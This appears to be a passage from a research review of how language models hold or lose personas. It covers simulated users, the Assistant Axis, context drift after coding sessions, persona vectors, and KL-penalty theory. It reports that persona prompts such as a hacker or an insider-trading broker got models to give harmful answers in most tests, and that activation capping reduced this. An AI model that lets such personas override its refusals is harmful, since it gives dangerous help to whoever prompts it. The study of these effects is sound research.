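Starting from a pretrained model gave the simulated user a more human style and better-timed endings, but no advantage in staying in role. To test role adherence, Naous and colleagues had the simulated user ask a multiple-choice question, and the chatbot replied that it wasn't sure and asked for the answer. The simulated user failed if it supplied one, since it was meant to be a person who wanted to know. To test whether it kept to its aim, the chatbot suggested a different topic, and the simulated user passed if it repeated its original question. Models that started from a chat version did slightly better on this at both sizes.

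After this much retraining, the old role was almost gone, but some of the assistant's manner remained. A study that measures only whether a model stays in role would miss the remaining manner.

Chat models that were only prompted to play the user did worse at staying in role. Llama 3 8B answered in 37% of the tests and GPT-4o in 61%. Naous and colleagues describe this as reverting to the assistant role, and it happened after a single exchange, far sooner than anything in the Lestat dialogues. But a helpful person might also answer, and there is no figure for real people. The test also left out pretrained models without user training, so it doesn't show whether they would have held the role better.

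### Where pretrained models do worse

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that pretrained models sometimes write messages that belong in another kind of conversation and can lose track of a speaker's intentions over a long context. In one WildChat conversation, a person asked a chatbot whether it was ChatGPT 4, then asked "What version are you". In place of that second question, the pretrained Mistral wrote "How can we make you the me?"

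The mixture account predicts this kind of wandering. Many people on the internet change the subject, and pretraining does not specifically train a model to continue as someone who stays on topic.

*Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem over whole conversations. Each simulated user had a task with one to seven requirements, and the researchers counted how many it conveyed to the chatbot. The 8-billion-parameter model that Naous and colleagues had trained from a pretrained model conveyed 88% of the requirements when tasks had one, but 47% when they had seven. GPT-5.6 Luna, a chat model given only a prompt, fell from 97% to 78%. The Naous model conveyed nothing from the task in 31% of its turns, compared with 7% for real people.

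Luna sounded much less human than the Llama-based model. A conversation passed the naturalness test if at least one of three detectors rated it as probably real. Luna's conversations passed 22% of the time with one requirement and 1% with seven, while the Llama-based model's pass rate fell from 76% to 29%. Each simulated user had to build on its own earlier messages, so these results come closer to measuring persistence than single replies do. But the two models differ in far more than their starting point, including whether they had any training as a user.

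A closer comparison favors starting from the chat version over the pretrained one. Gul and colleagues repeated the earlier training recipe on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, and the new model conveyed 76% of requirements on average, compared with 64% for the older model. It also passed the naturalness test more often (68% against 50%), the opposite of what Naous and colleagues had found. The data may explain this, because the newer model was trained on a later version of WildChat that left out conversations in which the user spoke only once, and two of the three detectors were trained on examples of real users from the same collection.

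They then continued with reinforcement learning, using a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.001). They rewarded the simulated user for covering its task, ending at the right time and avoiding detection by a classifier that they kept retraining to spot simulations. The share of requirements conveyed rose to 88% and the naturalness pass rate to 72%, although the scores from two of the three detectors fell. The extra training made a chat model better at a role other than the assistant's, which is evidence against the idea that more post-training strengthens the pull toward the assistant no matter what it rewards.

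A chat model may not need much training to lose the assistant's voice. In *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026) collected about a thousand messages from each of five volunteers and used most of them to train five copies of a Qwen3.5 chat model, adjusting only a small set of added weights. A judge model was shown pairs of real and simulated messages and had to pick the human one. It picked the simulated message 0.2% of the time before this training and 56% of the time after, where chance would be 50%.

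Other recent work also trains simulated users from chat models. For example, *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) starts from Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode switched off. This choice is practical if chat models follow the task better, but it leaves fewer direct comparisons with pretrained models.

### Different prompts for different models

The comparison by Kang and colleagues is confounded because the two kinds of model received different prompts. A pretrained model got the bare transcript, ending with a label for the next speaker. A chat model got the transcript inside a request to continue the conversation as the user. Each format suits its model, and anyone building a simulator would probably choose the same ones. But the chat model then has to write the user's words as an answer to a request, in the position where it was trained to write the assistant's replies.

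Prompt format affects how well chat models hold a role. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) reports that models played the user better when the conversation history labeled the simulated user's messages as the assistant's and the chatbot's as the user's. Gemma 3 needed its own prompt arrangement and began every message with "Okay", which the researchers deleted automatically.

Two results for Llama show how large such effects might be. Kang and colleagues measured perplexity on users' messages in WildChat and got 4.3 for the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and 5.3 for its chat version. Naous and colleagues did the same, also on WildChat, with the closely related Llama 3 8B and got 98.3 for the pretrained model and 26.2 for its chat version. The pretrained model had the lower perplexity in the first study but the higher in the second, and the two pretrained figures differ by a factor of more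 than 20.

One likely reason is that Naous and colleagues included opening messages, which have no earlier conversation to narrow down the speaker, whereas Kang and colleagues left them out. Adding the one-sentence summary of the user's aim halved the pretrained model's perplexity, to 48.1. Naous and colleagues may also have used Llama's chat format, whose special markers would be unfamiliar to a pretrained model. The test's set-up made a bigger difference here than post-training did.

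Evidence from non-conversational tasks suggests that the prompt format isn't the whole explanation. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) used transcripts of psychology experiments with about 208,000 participants to measure how much probability each model gave to what participants did next. Chat models did worse than their pretrained versions in almost every pair, and this held across several prompt formats. The average effect was small, with a Cohen's d (the difference in standard deviations) of 0.11 for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models.

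*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) also reports that post-training moved text away from human writing, in a test where both versions of a model continued the same human-written openings.

In the psychology data, the gap grew with each generation of Qwen's instruction-tuned models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Binz and colleagues take this as a sign that newer post-training does more damage. That is plausible, but pretraining also changed between generations, and nobody has measured how much more intensively Qwen's developers post-trained the later models.

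To test personas, the researchers put an interview before each transcript, giving the participant's age, gender, nationality and other details where available. The effect on prediction was between −0.02 and 0.02 for every model, pretrained or chat. The pretrained models were better at predicting people in general, but they gained almost nothing from a description of the particular person. This fits Kang and colleagues' point that a few traits hardly identify anyone. It also means that a better fit to human behaviour doesn't show that a model is more steerable.

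### What a long comparison would need

Testing one reply after a real conversation also has a weakness as a way to study persistence. The person's earlier messages are always genuine, so a model's slips never enter the text and can't build on each other.

Zhu and colleagues show that the quality of a character's earlier lines affects how well a model continues the role. They took five real role-playing conversations of more than 20 turns and rewrote the character's earlier lines to make them better or worse, leaving the user's messages unchanged. Four models then continued each version. The better lines raised the average score by about 0.21 on a five-point scale, and the worse ones lowered it by about 0.13. The effect is modest, but in a dialogue of a hundred rounds a model must keep building on its own lines, so scores for single replies probably overstate how well models do in long dialogues,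 especially pretrained models that wander.

*Point of Order* (2025), a study of simulated civic meetings, measured how accurately the speaker of a turn could be identified from its text, both early and late in long simulations. This accuracy changed by 0.128 on average between early and late turns when the models had only a persona prompt, and by 0.080 after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models' later turns were often easier to attribute than their earlier ones, so a persona doesn't have to fade as a simulation gets longer. But the study compared prompting with fine-tuning, so it doesn't show the effect of the original chat training.

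A direct test would give a pretrained model and its chat version the same persona in the same plain transcript, perhaps a page of Lestat's earlier interview answers. Each model would then continue from its own replies for a hundred rounds. Repeating the test in the chat format would show how much the prompt format affects the results.

The researchers would also need to adapt the measure of reversion. A chat model's replies without a persona are a baseline it can return to, but a pretrained model's replies without a persona depend on whatever text comes before. The researchers would need to score loss of the character separately from movement toward the assistant, with the chat version's replies without a persona as the reference for both models. If both models lost Lestat but only the chat version came to sound like the assistant, post-training would explain the movement toward the assistant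 but not the loss of the character. If the pretrained model kept him for the full hundred rounds while the chat version lost him, post-training would be the likely cause of the loss too.

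## How firmly post-training ties a model to the assistant character

Comparisons of what pretrained and chat models write are hard to interpret because each kind of model needs its own kind of prompt. Researchers can also study a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. If the activations differ consistently between two kinds of text, researchers can treat that difference as a direction and measure how far along it a reply lies. *The Assistant Axis* applies this method to characters in three finished chat models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

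### Building the Assistant Axis

The researchers began with 275 roles, including editor, jester, ghost and hive. Each role had five system prompts, and the model answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 replies per role. One question was "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?", which a diplomat and a cynic should answer differently.

A judge model then sorted the replies by whether the model had played the role fully, played it partly while still claiming to be an AI, or ignored or refused it. The researchers discarded the last group. They averaged the activations at a middle layer over all tokens in the remaining replies, keeping full and partial role-play separate, which produced between 377 and 463 role vectors per model. For the default assistant, they averaged activations from another 1,200 replies to the same questions, generated with no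 system prompt or a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself".

Principal component analysis finds the direction, or component, along which a set of vectors varies most, then the one that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Between 4 and 19 components covered 70% of the variation among the roles. The first component was much the same in all three models, with bards, ghosts and hermits at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other.

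The default assistant was almost at one end of this first component. On a scale where 0 and 1 are the two most extreme roles, it was 0.03 from the nearer end. On each of the next nine components, it was 0.27 to 0.50 from the nearer end, where 0.50 is the exact middle.

The researchers then defined the Assistant Axis directly:

axis = average activation of default replies − average of the vectors for fully played roles

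This direction was close to the first component, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The direct definition is safer for other models because the first component doesn't always separate the assistant from other characters, and in Llama 3.1 70B it didn't.

The 0.03 figure shows that the default assistant is an unusual character, but it doesn't measure how hard it is to move the model away from that character. The figure also depends on the list of roles. A list of 275 office jobs, with no ghosts or bards, might well have produced a different main component.

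### What the pretrained model already has

To find out whether post-training creates this arrangement, the researchers recorded the activations of the pretrained version of Gemma 2 27B as it processed the chat version's replies. The first three components were almost the same as in the chat version, with cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83. The default assistant's replies were again near one end of the first component.

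The assistant's extreme position is therefore poor evidence of strong post-training, since a model without that training puts the same replies in the same place. But the pretrained Gemma was reading these replies, not writing them, so the comparison shows that it distinguishes the characters but not which of them it would tend to write as.

Anthropic's summary for general readers says the axes in pretrained and post-trained models looked very similar. The published comparison of components covers only Gemma and relies on the chat version's text.

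A second experiment used text that pretrained models wrote themselves. The researchers took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the pretrained versions, adding a multiple of the axis to the activations as each model wrote. The models completed phrases such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as" 400 times for each combination of phrase and steering strength.

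Steering toward the assistant end produced more speakers with supportive or professional jobs, such as therapists and consultants, and fewer with a religious or spiritual purpose. The speakers also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Gemma's speakers became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's became less creative and less curious.

Before post-training, the axis seems to represent something like "helpful professional person", and the association with being an AI probably comes later. This supports Marks and colleagues' view that post-training largely selects a character the model can already write.

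### A loose tether

Steering the chat models along the axis changed how readily they gave up their assistant identity. The researchers chose 50 roles that resemble the assistant, such as economist and debugger, because models often accept such a role while still saying they are an AI. When told to be a secretary and asked for its name, Qwen answered "My name is Qwen," but when also steered away from the assistant, it said it was Evelyn Carter. Much stronger steering tended to produce mystical, theatrical prose whatever the role.

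A prompt can also move a model far from the assistant character. The researchers tested 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a persona likely to answer it, such as a hacker or a tax evader. The models gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when given the question alone. Each test covered a single reply, so the results show how easily a persona can displace trained behaviour but not how long the effect lasts.

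The long-conversation results fit less well with the idea that a heavily trained model is firmly attached to the assistant character. The researchers simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects: coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. Another model played the user, and the chat model had no system prompt, so it had not been asked to play a different character.

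In the therapy-like and philosophical conversations, all three chat models moved well away from the assistant end, regardless of which of three models played the user. Gemma also moved somewhat during writing tasks, probably because some users wanted a particular literary voice. In a separate case study, a simulated user grew attached to Llama. Llama first said, "My primary goal is to provide assistance," and later said, "I've never interacted with anyone like you before."

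No rival character was assigned here, so the default persona should have been most stable if post-training simply created a strong pull toward it. The researchers conclude that post-training moves a model into the assistant's region but "only loosely tethers" it there.

The text of the user's latest message alone explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the axis. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the model near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures and demands that it describe its inner experience moved it away. The model seems to adapt its voice to each message more than it drifts steadily, although each message also depends on the conversation before it.

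A loosely tied model can also drift back toward the assistant. In one conversation, a prompt assigned Qwen the role of an information broker who dealt in insider trading. Questions about the broker's background moved it further from the assistant, while requests for practical explanations moved it closer. After enough of these explanations, Qwen was back in the assistant's usual range and refused half the time when asked for help with a fake passport, though it had consistently answered earlier unethical requests. This is only one conversation, but it is consistent with Luz de Araujo and colleagues' finding that models lost their personas faster in task dialogues.

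The researchers could also tighten the tether artificially, with a method called activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation at one layer, v is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along the axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 10 and the position is 12, nothing changes. If the position is 7, the formula adds 3v to h, which raises the position to 10.

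Applying capping to several layers of Qwen and Llama at once reduced harmful answers to the persona prompts by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four ability tests. Ordinary post-training had evidently not tied the models to the assistant character as firmly as it could have been. With capping, Qwen would still play the information broker, but it refused unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. At least in that case, the model could play a character while staying near the assistant end.

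None of the three models had reasoning training in use. The study also did not vary how heavily they were post-trained, so it can't show whether more post-training would have weakened or strengthened their tie to the assistant character.

### Twenty-three models after a coding session

*ContextEcho* examines drift in much longer contexts. Its main comparison uses a real session in which Claude Code worked for 9,643 steps. For each of 12 points in the session, the researchers gave each model about 30,000 characters of the preceding text, followed by an unrelated question such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" In the control condition, meaningless filler of the same length replaced the session.

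A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3. An answer that simply chose Python and gave a reason scored 0, while one that disclaimed personal preferences, as a cautious assistant might, scored 3. Drift is the score after filler minus the score after the real session, averaged over five questions about the model and coding.

Seventeen of the 23 models drifted by at least 0.30 points. The table shows some of the variation.

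| Model | After filler | After coding session | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.63 | 1.98 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 2.95 | 2.57 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| Command R7B | 2.35 | 2.50 | −0.15 |

A small drift doesn't always mean that a model is firmly attached to the cautious assistant. Opus 4.1 scored only 0.88 after filler, so it was already stating preferences and had little room to drift further. Llama 3.3 70B kept the cautious manner, but it moved far along the Assistant Axis in philosophical conversations. A single "firmness" score for each model would hide these differences.

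The change was mostly in manner. In six models that drifted, answers to questions such as "Who are you?" changed by only 0.09 points on average. Such a model would still say it is an AI, but it would also name a favourite language.

The drift also appeared early, whereas Lestat's built up gradually. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shifted after the first step of the session, and Sonnet 4.6 had shifted by step 25. In a larger set of 57 sessions, drift was present at the first checkpoint and declined slightly afterwards. Shuffled text and text from unrelated sessions had about the same effect as the real history, so the kind of text seems to matter more than the particular events.

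The size of the effect is uncertain because it depends on the judge. Across the 57 sessions, Claude Sonnet 5's average drift was 0.17 on the main judge's scores, −0.12 on another's, and 0.04 on the consensus of five judges. Differences between models were more consistent across judges, with all five scoring Haiku and GPT-5.5 higher on drift than Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8.

Tests in September 2026 found drift of 1.20 in Claude Opus 5, 0.16 in Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 in GPT-6. Newer models are therefore not consistently more or less stable. These differences can't be attributed to post-training intensity, because developers haven't published comparable measures of it. The main comparison also used a session written by Claude for all 23 models, so most were responding to another model's writing.

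### Which text dominates the context

Lestat drifted toward the assistant, while the models in therapy-like conversations and coding sessions drifted away from it. Both directions make sense if a chat model still partly works like a pretrained model, continuing as whichever speaker the text makes likely.

Nearly all the text in Lestat's task dialogues suits an assistant. A therapy-like conversation fills the context with confidences and the model's own sympathetic replies, which suit a friend or companion. The coding sessions contain many pages of an agent making decisions and reporting on its work, and someone who works like that might have a favourite language.

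*The Assistant Axis* found that models stayed near the assistant end during coding conversations, which seems to conflict with *ContextEcho*. But *The Assistant Axis* measured the models while they answered coding requests, whereas *ContextEcho* asks a personal question afterwards. The two studies also measure different things. When the *ContextEcho* team steered Qwen 3 32B back along the Assistant Axis after a coding session, its internal position recovered, but its answers did not become more cautious, and their average score fell by 0.24. The team steered only one layer, so a different set-up might have worked, but measuring a model's position on the axis is no substitute for measuring its behaviour.

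The context explanation still doesn't account for the personas that faded in interviews. A constant bias toward the assistant may be part of the reason. It would have to be weak enough for a few emotional messages to outweigh it, but persistent enough to have a visible effect over a hundred rounds. Post-training is the obvious source, but to test this, researchers would need to measure the bias at different stages of training.

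### Persona directions at each stage of training

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues made some of these measurements on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026). They followed four traits: evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor. For each trait, the model wrote about a character who had it and one who had its opposite. The researchers kept the replies that clearly showed the intended trait and took the difference between the two groups' average activations. This difference is called a persona vector, although it represents a trait, not a whole character such as Lestat.

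Researchers extracted vectors from 17 pretraining checkpoints and tested each by steering. Usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining. They may form even earlier, but the method only works once a model can write coherent text.

The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, so the directions changed considerably. But vectors from early checkpoints could still steer the finished Instruct model, so post-training (SFT, DPO and RLVR) had not erased these traits.

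Post-training did change how strongly the vectors worked. SFT weakened the impolite vector, which the researchers attribute to the polite example replies. The evil and sycophantic vectors weakened only at DPO, and RLVR had little further effect. More training therefore didn't suppress every trait equally, and what the training data rewarded probably mattered. Moskvoretskii and colleagues summarise post-training as turning the volume of existing personas up or down.

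That description fits these four traits reasonably well, but the pattern varies between models. In a second model, Apertus 8B, post-training suppressed the traits less overall, although most of the pretraining vectors for evil became almost ineffective. It is also unclear how the result applies to a harmless character, since developers have good reasons to suppress evil and sycophancy in particular.

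The effects of steering are also modest. In pretrained models, evil vectors raised the average evil score by 4 to 26 points out of 100, depending on whether the text was a description, a dialogue or a story. A vector can raise the average score while the model still gives many harmless replies.

Clark (2026), in *AntiPaSTO*, also compares stages of Olmo 3, using a different kind of steering. Clark trains a small add-on to the model on 800 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they call the model honest or dishonest. Turning the add-on one way should make the model favour honesty, and reversing it should do the opposite. Clark tests this on 1,360 moral dilemmas in which honesty conflicts with another value, and scores how well the model's choices move in both directions.

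Across seven Olmo 3 models, this kind of steerability correlated with the stage of post-training. The evidence is preliminary, and Clark leaves a systematic study to future work. Repeating the training with a different random seed typically changes the score by about 5 to 7 points, which is large compared with the 25.7 of a successful result on the larger Qwen3 14B, so a difference of a few points between SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning could easily be chance.

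Both studies measure short replies and change the model's activations directly, whereas a user can only change the text. Clark gives the example of a model that is asked whether a white lie is acceptable to avoid blame. The model still defends honesty when it is told to pretend to be dishonest, but it says the lie is fine when it is steered toward dishonesty. A trait can therefore survive post-training in a form that steering can bring out but a prompt can't.

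## What the KL penalty does to a persona

In Olmo 3, the vectors for evil and sycophancy weakened only at the preference-training stage. Developers have traditionally used a KL penalty at this stage, so it is a natural place to examine the first explanation, strong optimization with a weak penalty. For a single prompt, the theory of KL-penalized training predicts exactly how often a fully trained model stays in character, given how often the reference model does, how much the reward differs between in-character and out-of-character replies, and the penalty's weight, β. Nearly all of this theory concerns single replies, so it applies directly to steerability and default collapse but only indirectly to persistence.

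### The objective and its optimum

RLHF looks for the model π that scores highest on this objective:

J(π) = average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives reply y to a given prompt, and π_ref(y) is the same probability for the reference model. KL(π, π_ref) is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the replies that the model in training writes. It is 0 if the two models behave identically, and it grows as the model in training writes more replies that the reference model would rarely write.

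Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain which model wins. Take this candidate:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The reward for reply y is r(y), and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. If we put this in place of the reward in the objective, the π_ref terms cancel:

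J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π, π*)

The first term is the same for every model. The second is best when the KL divergence is 0, which happens only when π equals π*. So the optimal model is π*, the reference model with each reply's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled. DPO has the same optimum.

Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating. The reference model is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and a small β gives the evidence more weight. Lambert calls the result a "reward-tilted reference" in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training.

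For personas, the useful quantity is the odds between two kinds of reply. Z cancels when we divide one probability by the other. If the first kind earns Δ more reward than the second, then:

odds after training = odds in the reference model × exp(Δ/β)

### A persona that starts at 95%

Suppose the reference model, prompted to play Lestat, stays in character in 95% of its replies and sounds like the assistant in the other 5%, so the odds are 19 to 1 in Lestat's favour. Suppose also that the reward is 0.5 higher for assistant-style replies.

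With β = 0.5, training divides Lestat's odds by exp(0.5/0.5), or about 2.72. That leaves odds of 7 to 1, so the persona appears in about 87% of replies. With β = 0.1, training divides the odds by exp(5), or about 148, and the persona appears in 11% of replies. At a β of about 0.17, it appears in half of them.

The result depends heavily on β because the penalty is β times the KL divergence. Moving from 95% in character to 11% raises the average reward by about 0.42 and produces a KL divergence of about 2.3. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.23, which is smaller than the gain in reward, so the model scores better overall by moving. At β = 0.5 the penalty is 1.15, and the model would score worse than if it hadn't moved at all.

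| β | Reward favours the assistant by 0.5 | No reward gap | Reward favours the character by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% in character | 95% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 95% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 11% | 95% | 99.96% |
| 0.05 | 0.09% | 95% | over 99.99% |

The middle column never changes because the reward scores Lestat and the assistant equally. exp(Δ/β) is then 1 for any β above zero, and the model keeps the reference model's balance between the two. In the last column, where Lestat scores higher, weakening the penalty makes the persona stronger. The reward therefore determines which persona training favors, and β determines how much training amplifies the reward gap. A weak KL penalty erases a persona only if the reward scores the assistant above the character.

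*Enhancing Persona Following at Decoding Time via Dynamic Importance Estimation* (2026) illustrates the last column with a real model. Its role-play method tilts the model's probabilities toward a persona as it writes, without retraining. As the researchers lowered β from 2.0 to 0.25 on CharacterEval, a role-play test, the replies at first fitted the characters better. When β became too small, the text strayed so far from what the original model would write that persona scores fell again. The worked example shows no such drop because it assumes the reward measures exactly what we want.

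The example also assumes that all in-character replies get the same reward. In reality some will score higher than others, and a small β heavily favours the best of them. Suppose 1% of Lestat's replies are useful enough to get the same reward as the assistant's. At β = 0.1, the model then stays in character in 24% of replies instead of 11%, and about 60% of those in-character replies come from the useful 1%. A weak penalty may therefore preserve Lestat's name and accent while making him much more helpful. A test that checks only whether the model stays in role would miss that change.

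### How a narrow majority becomes a landslide

A reward gap of 0.5 can arise from a mild preference among raters. Reward models usually learn from pairs of replies under the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that raters prefer the first reply with probability exp(r₁)/(exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the two replies' rewards. Under this model, a gap of 0.5 means that raters choose the assistant-style reply 62% of the time.

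Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, combine this rule with the optimum above. If a share p of raters prefers one of two replies, that reply's probability after training is proportional to

π_ref(y) × p^(1/β)

With β = 0.1, training raises each reply's share of rater preference to the tenth power. Suppose the reference model finds two replies equally likely and raters prefer the first by 55 to 45. The new odds are (55/45)^10, or about 7.4 to 1, so the trained model gives the first reply about 88% of the time. If raters prefer it by 80 to 20, that rises to 99.9999%. Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1. At 0.01 the exponent is 100, so a 51 to 49 preference becomes about 98 to 2.

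Close votes are common. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37% disagreement rate in HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset of human preferences about chatbot replies. Much of that disagreement may be random error, which amplifying the majority would usefully filter out. But some of it is presumably taste, and training could turn a slight general preference for a neutral tone over a theatrical one into a near-universal habit.

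They also suggest that a model would choose one of two synonyms nearly all the time even if people had no strong preference between them. This requires at least a small majority for one word, because an exact tie leaves the reference model's odds unchanged. If people preferred one word 52% to 48% and β were 0.01, the model would choose that word more than 99.9% of the time.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case "preference collapse", where the model effectively ignores minority preferences. They emphasise a different part of the formula, the reference model π_ref. Even a reward model that represents people's preferences perfectly doesn't make the trained model match them, because the optimum also depends on π_ref and inherits any bias it has.

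For a custom persona, inheriting the reference model's bias can help or hurt. In the worked example, the reference model is biased toward Lestat, and a strong penalty preserves that bias. But the reference model in RLHF is normally the model after SFT. If SFT has already lowered Lestat's share from 95% to 70%, even the strongest penalty will only hold it at 70%. With β = 0.5 and the same reward gap, it falls to 46%. This matters for models like Olmo 3 Think, which lost diversity almost entirely during SFT, before any KL penalty could apply.

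### When collapse is the correct solution

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model's replies can become alike even when the training run has no fault, such as poor exploration or unstable updates. Training with a KL penalty moves the model toward π*, and under common settings π* itself puts nearly all its probability on one kind of reply, so a better optimizer would just produce this result more reliably.

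They give two reasons. The first is that the odds change exponentially with the reward difference divided by β. When β is as low as 0.001, a reward difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds by exp(10), or about 22,000. In the Lestat example, that would leave the persona in fewer than one reply in a thousand. A gap this small could come from almost anything, including a reward model scoring tidy formatting slightly higher.

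The second reason is that when two replies earn equal rewards, π* keeps the reference model's odds between them. If one correct solution is a hundred times as likely as another in the reference model, it is still a hundred times as likely in π*, and GX-Chen and colleagues point out that lowering β does not change this ratio. Such ties are common in RLVR, where every correct answer earns the same reward.

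"Collapse" means something slightly different in each case. With unequal rewards, training makes the model narrower than the reference model. With equal rewards, training preserves the reference model's balance among the rewarded replies, so the result is narrow only compared with an even spread. A Lestat who starts at 95% therefore loses nothing under equal rewards, but a character the reference model seldom plays will stay rare under a KL penalty unless the reward favours him.

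GX-Chen and colleagues also doubt that the choice of divergence is decisive, because they found that β and the size of the reward gaps relative to the reference probabilities matter more. They also found that either the usual "reverse" KL or the "forward" version, which averages over the reference model's replies, can produce a narrow target, although researchers often say that reverse KL makes a model seek a single peak and forward KL makes it cover all of them. Li et al. (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, give the choice more weight and report that a different divergence helps a model keep a broad range of solutions.

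### Where the penalty does preserve variety

However, Korbak and colleagues argued in 2022 against removing the penalty. Without it, the model that maximizes reward always writes the highest-scoring reply, even if the reward is perfect and another reply is almost as good. They credit the penalty with preserving a model's fluency and variety.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) makes this point more strongly. It proves that the penalised optimum gives every option some probability as long as the reference model does, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. The proof is correct, but that probability can be very small. At β = 0.05, Lestat appears in roughly one in 1,200 replies, so his user would reasonably consider the persona lost.

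Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL term itself, which seems to contradict Korbak and colleagues. The disagreement is smaller than it looks. The KL penalty can be split into two parts:

−KL(π, π_ref) = entropy of π + average of log π_ref(y)

One part of the KL penalty encourages variety by favoring higher entropy, which means spreading probability over more replies. The other part encourages replies that are likely under the reference model. A single β controls both, so lowering it to give the reward more weight also weakens the encouragement of variety. Researchers who objected to this coupling tested it with DPO on a Mistral 7B chat model at β = 0.1. When asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close relative, the model kept using the same name and relationship. The stories became more varied when the researchers increased the weight on entropy alone.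 The prompt didn't specify the doctor's name or which relative to include, so this is default collapse, and the test doesn't show whether the model could have varied them on request.

Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) provide some of the clearest early evidence for the penalty in *SuperHF*. They used a simpler method than RLHF, in which the model wrote a batch of replies to a question and a reward model picked the best. They then fine-tuned the model on that reply with a KL penalty, and repeated the process. They compared two runs from the pretrained model LLaMA-7B that differed only in the penalty's coefficient. With a coefficient of 0, the model reached the highest rewards but gave very similar replies to different questions. With 0.35, the reward levelled off slightly lower, and the replies were almost as varied as the original model's.

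The collapsed replies in some of their models included apologetic refusals, irrelevant platitudes and invented messages from the technical support team of a large technology company. The support messages are close to being a persona, although nobody had asked the models to adopt one.

Mukobi and colleagues also tried KL coefficients from 0 to 0.5 across five random seeds. When they started from an instruction-tuned model, a wider range of coefficients produced both high reward and varied replies, so the effect of a given penalty depends on the starting model. Their coefficient isn't directly comparable with β in RLHF, because they measured the divergence in the opposite direction and trained by imitation. Their training prompts also included only the first question of each conversation.

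*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen et al., 2025) reports the same trade-off in a setting small enough to analyse mathematically. A one-layer model learned to find routes through a network of 100 points, with a reward of 1 for a valid route. Without a KL penalty, it reached 100% accuracy on the training problems, but the variety of its routes kept falling afterwards, until it produced the same route in all 100 attempts at a problem. With a penalty, it still produced many different routes but made more mistakes.

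They describe the penalty as both helpful and harmful. If the starting model seldom takes a good route, the penalty keeps that route from disappearing but also from becoming common. An unusual character would presumably face the same limit, although finding routes is very different from playing a character like Lestat.

These results are compatible because the comparisons use different baselines. Training with a KL penalty generally preserves more variety than training without one, but a model trained with a weak penalty can still lose most of the reference model's variety.

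### What happens at exactly zero

Developers have been moving toward training without a KL penalty. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) traces this change in work with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several answers to the same prompt against each other. When an automatic check supplied the reward, researchers reduced the penalty's weight, β, from 0.04 to 0.001 and then often to zero, because the model had no learned reward model to exploit. Lambert reports that the recipes for GLM-5 and for Kimi's models from K2 to K3 have no KL penalty.

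The worked example's conclusion that the persona stays at 95% when there is no reward gap holds for any β above zero, however small. When β is exactly zero and the rewards are equal, the objective has the same value at 95%, 50% or 5%, so where the model ends up depends on the path training takes.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse that path for idealised training. For two outcomes i and j, they show that

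rate of change of log(p_i/p_j) = p_i × a_i − p_j × a_j

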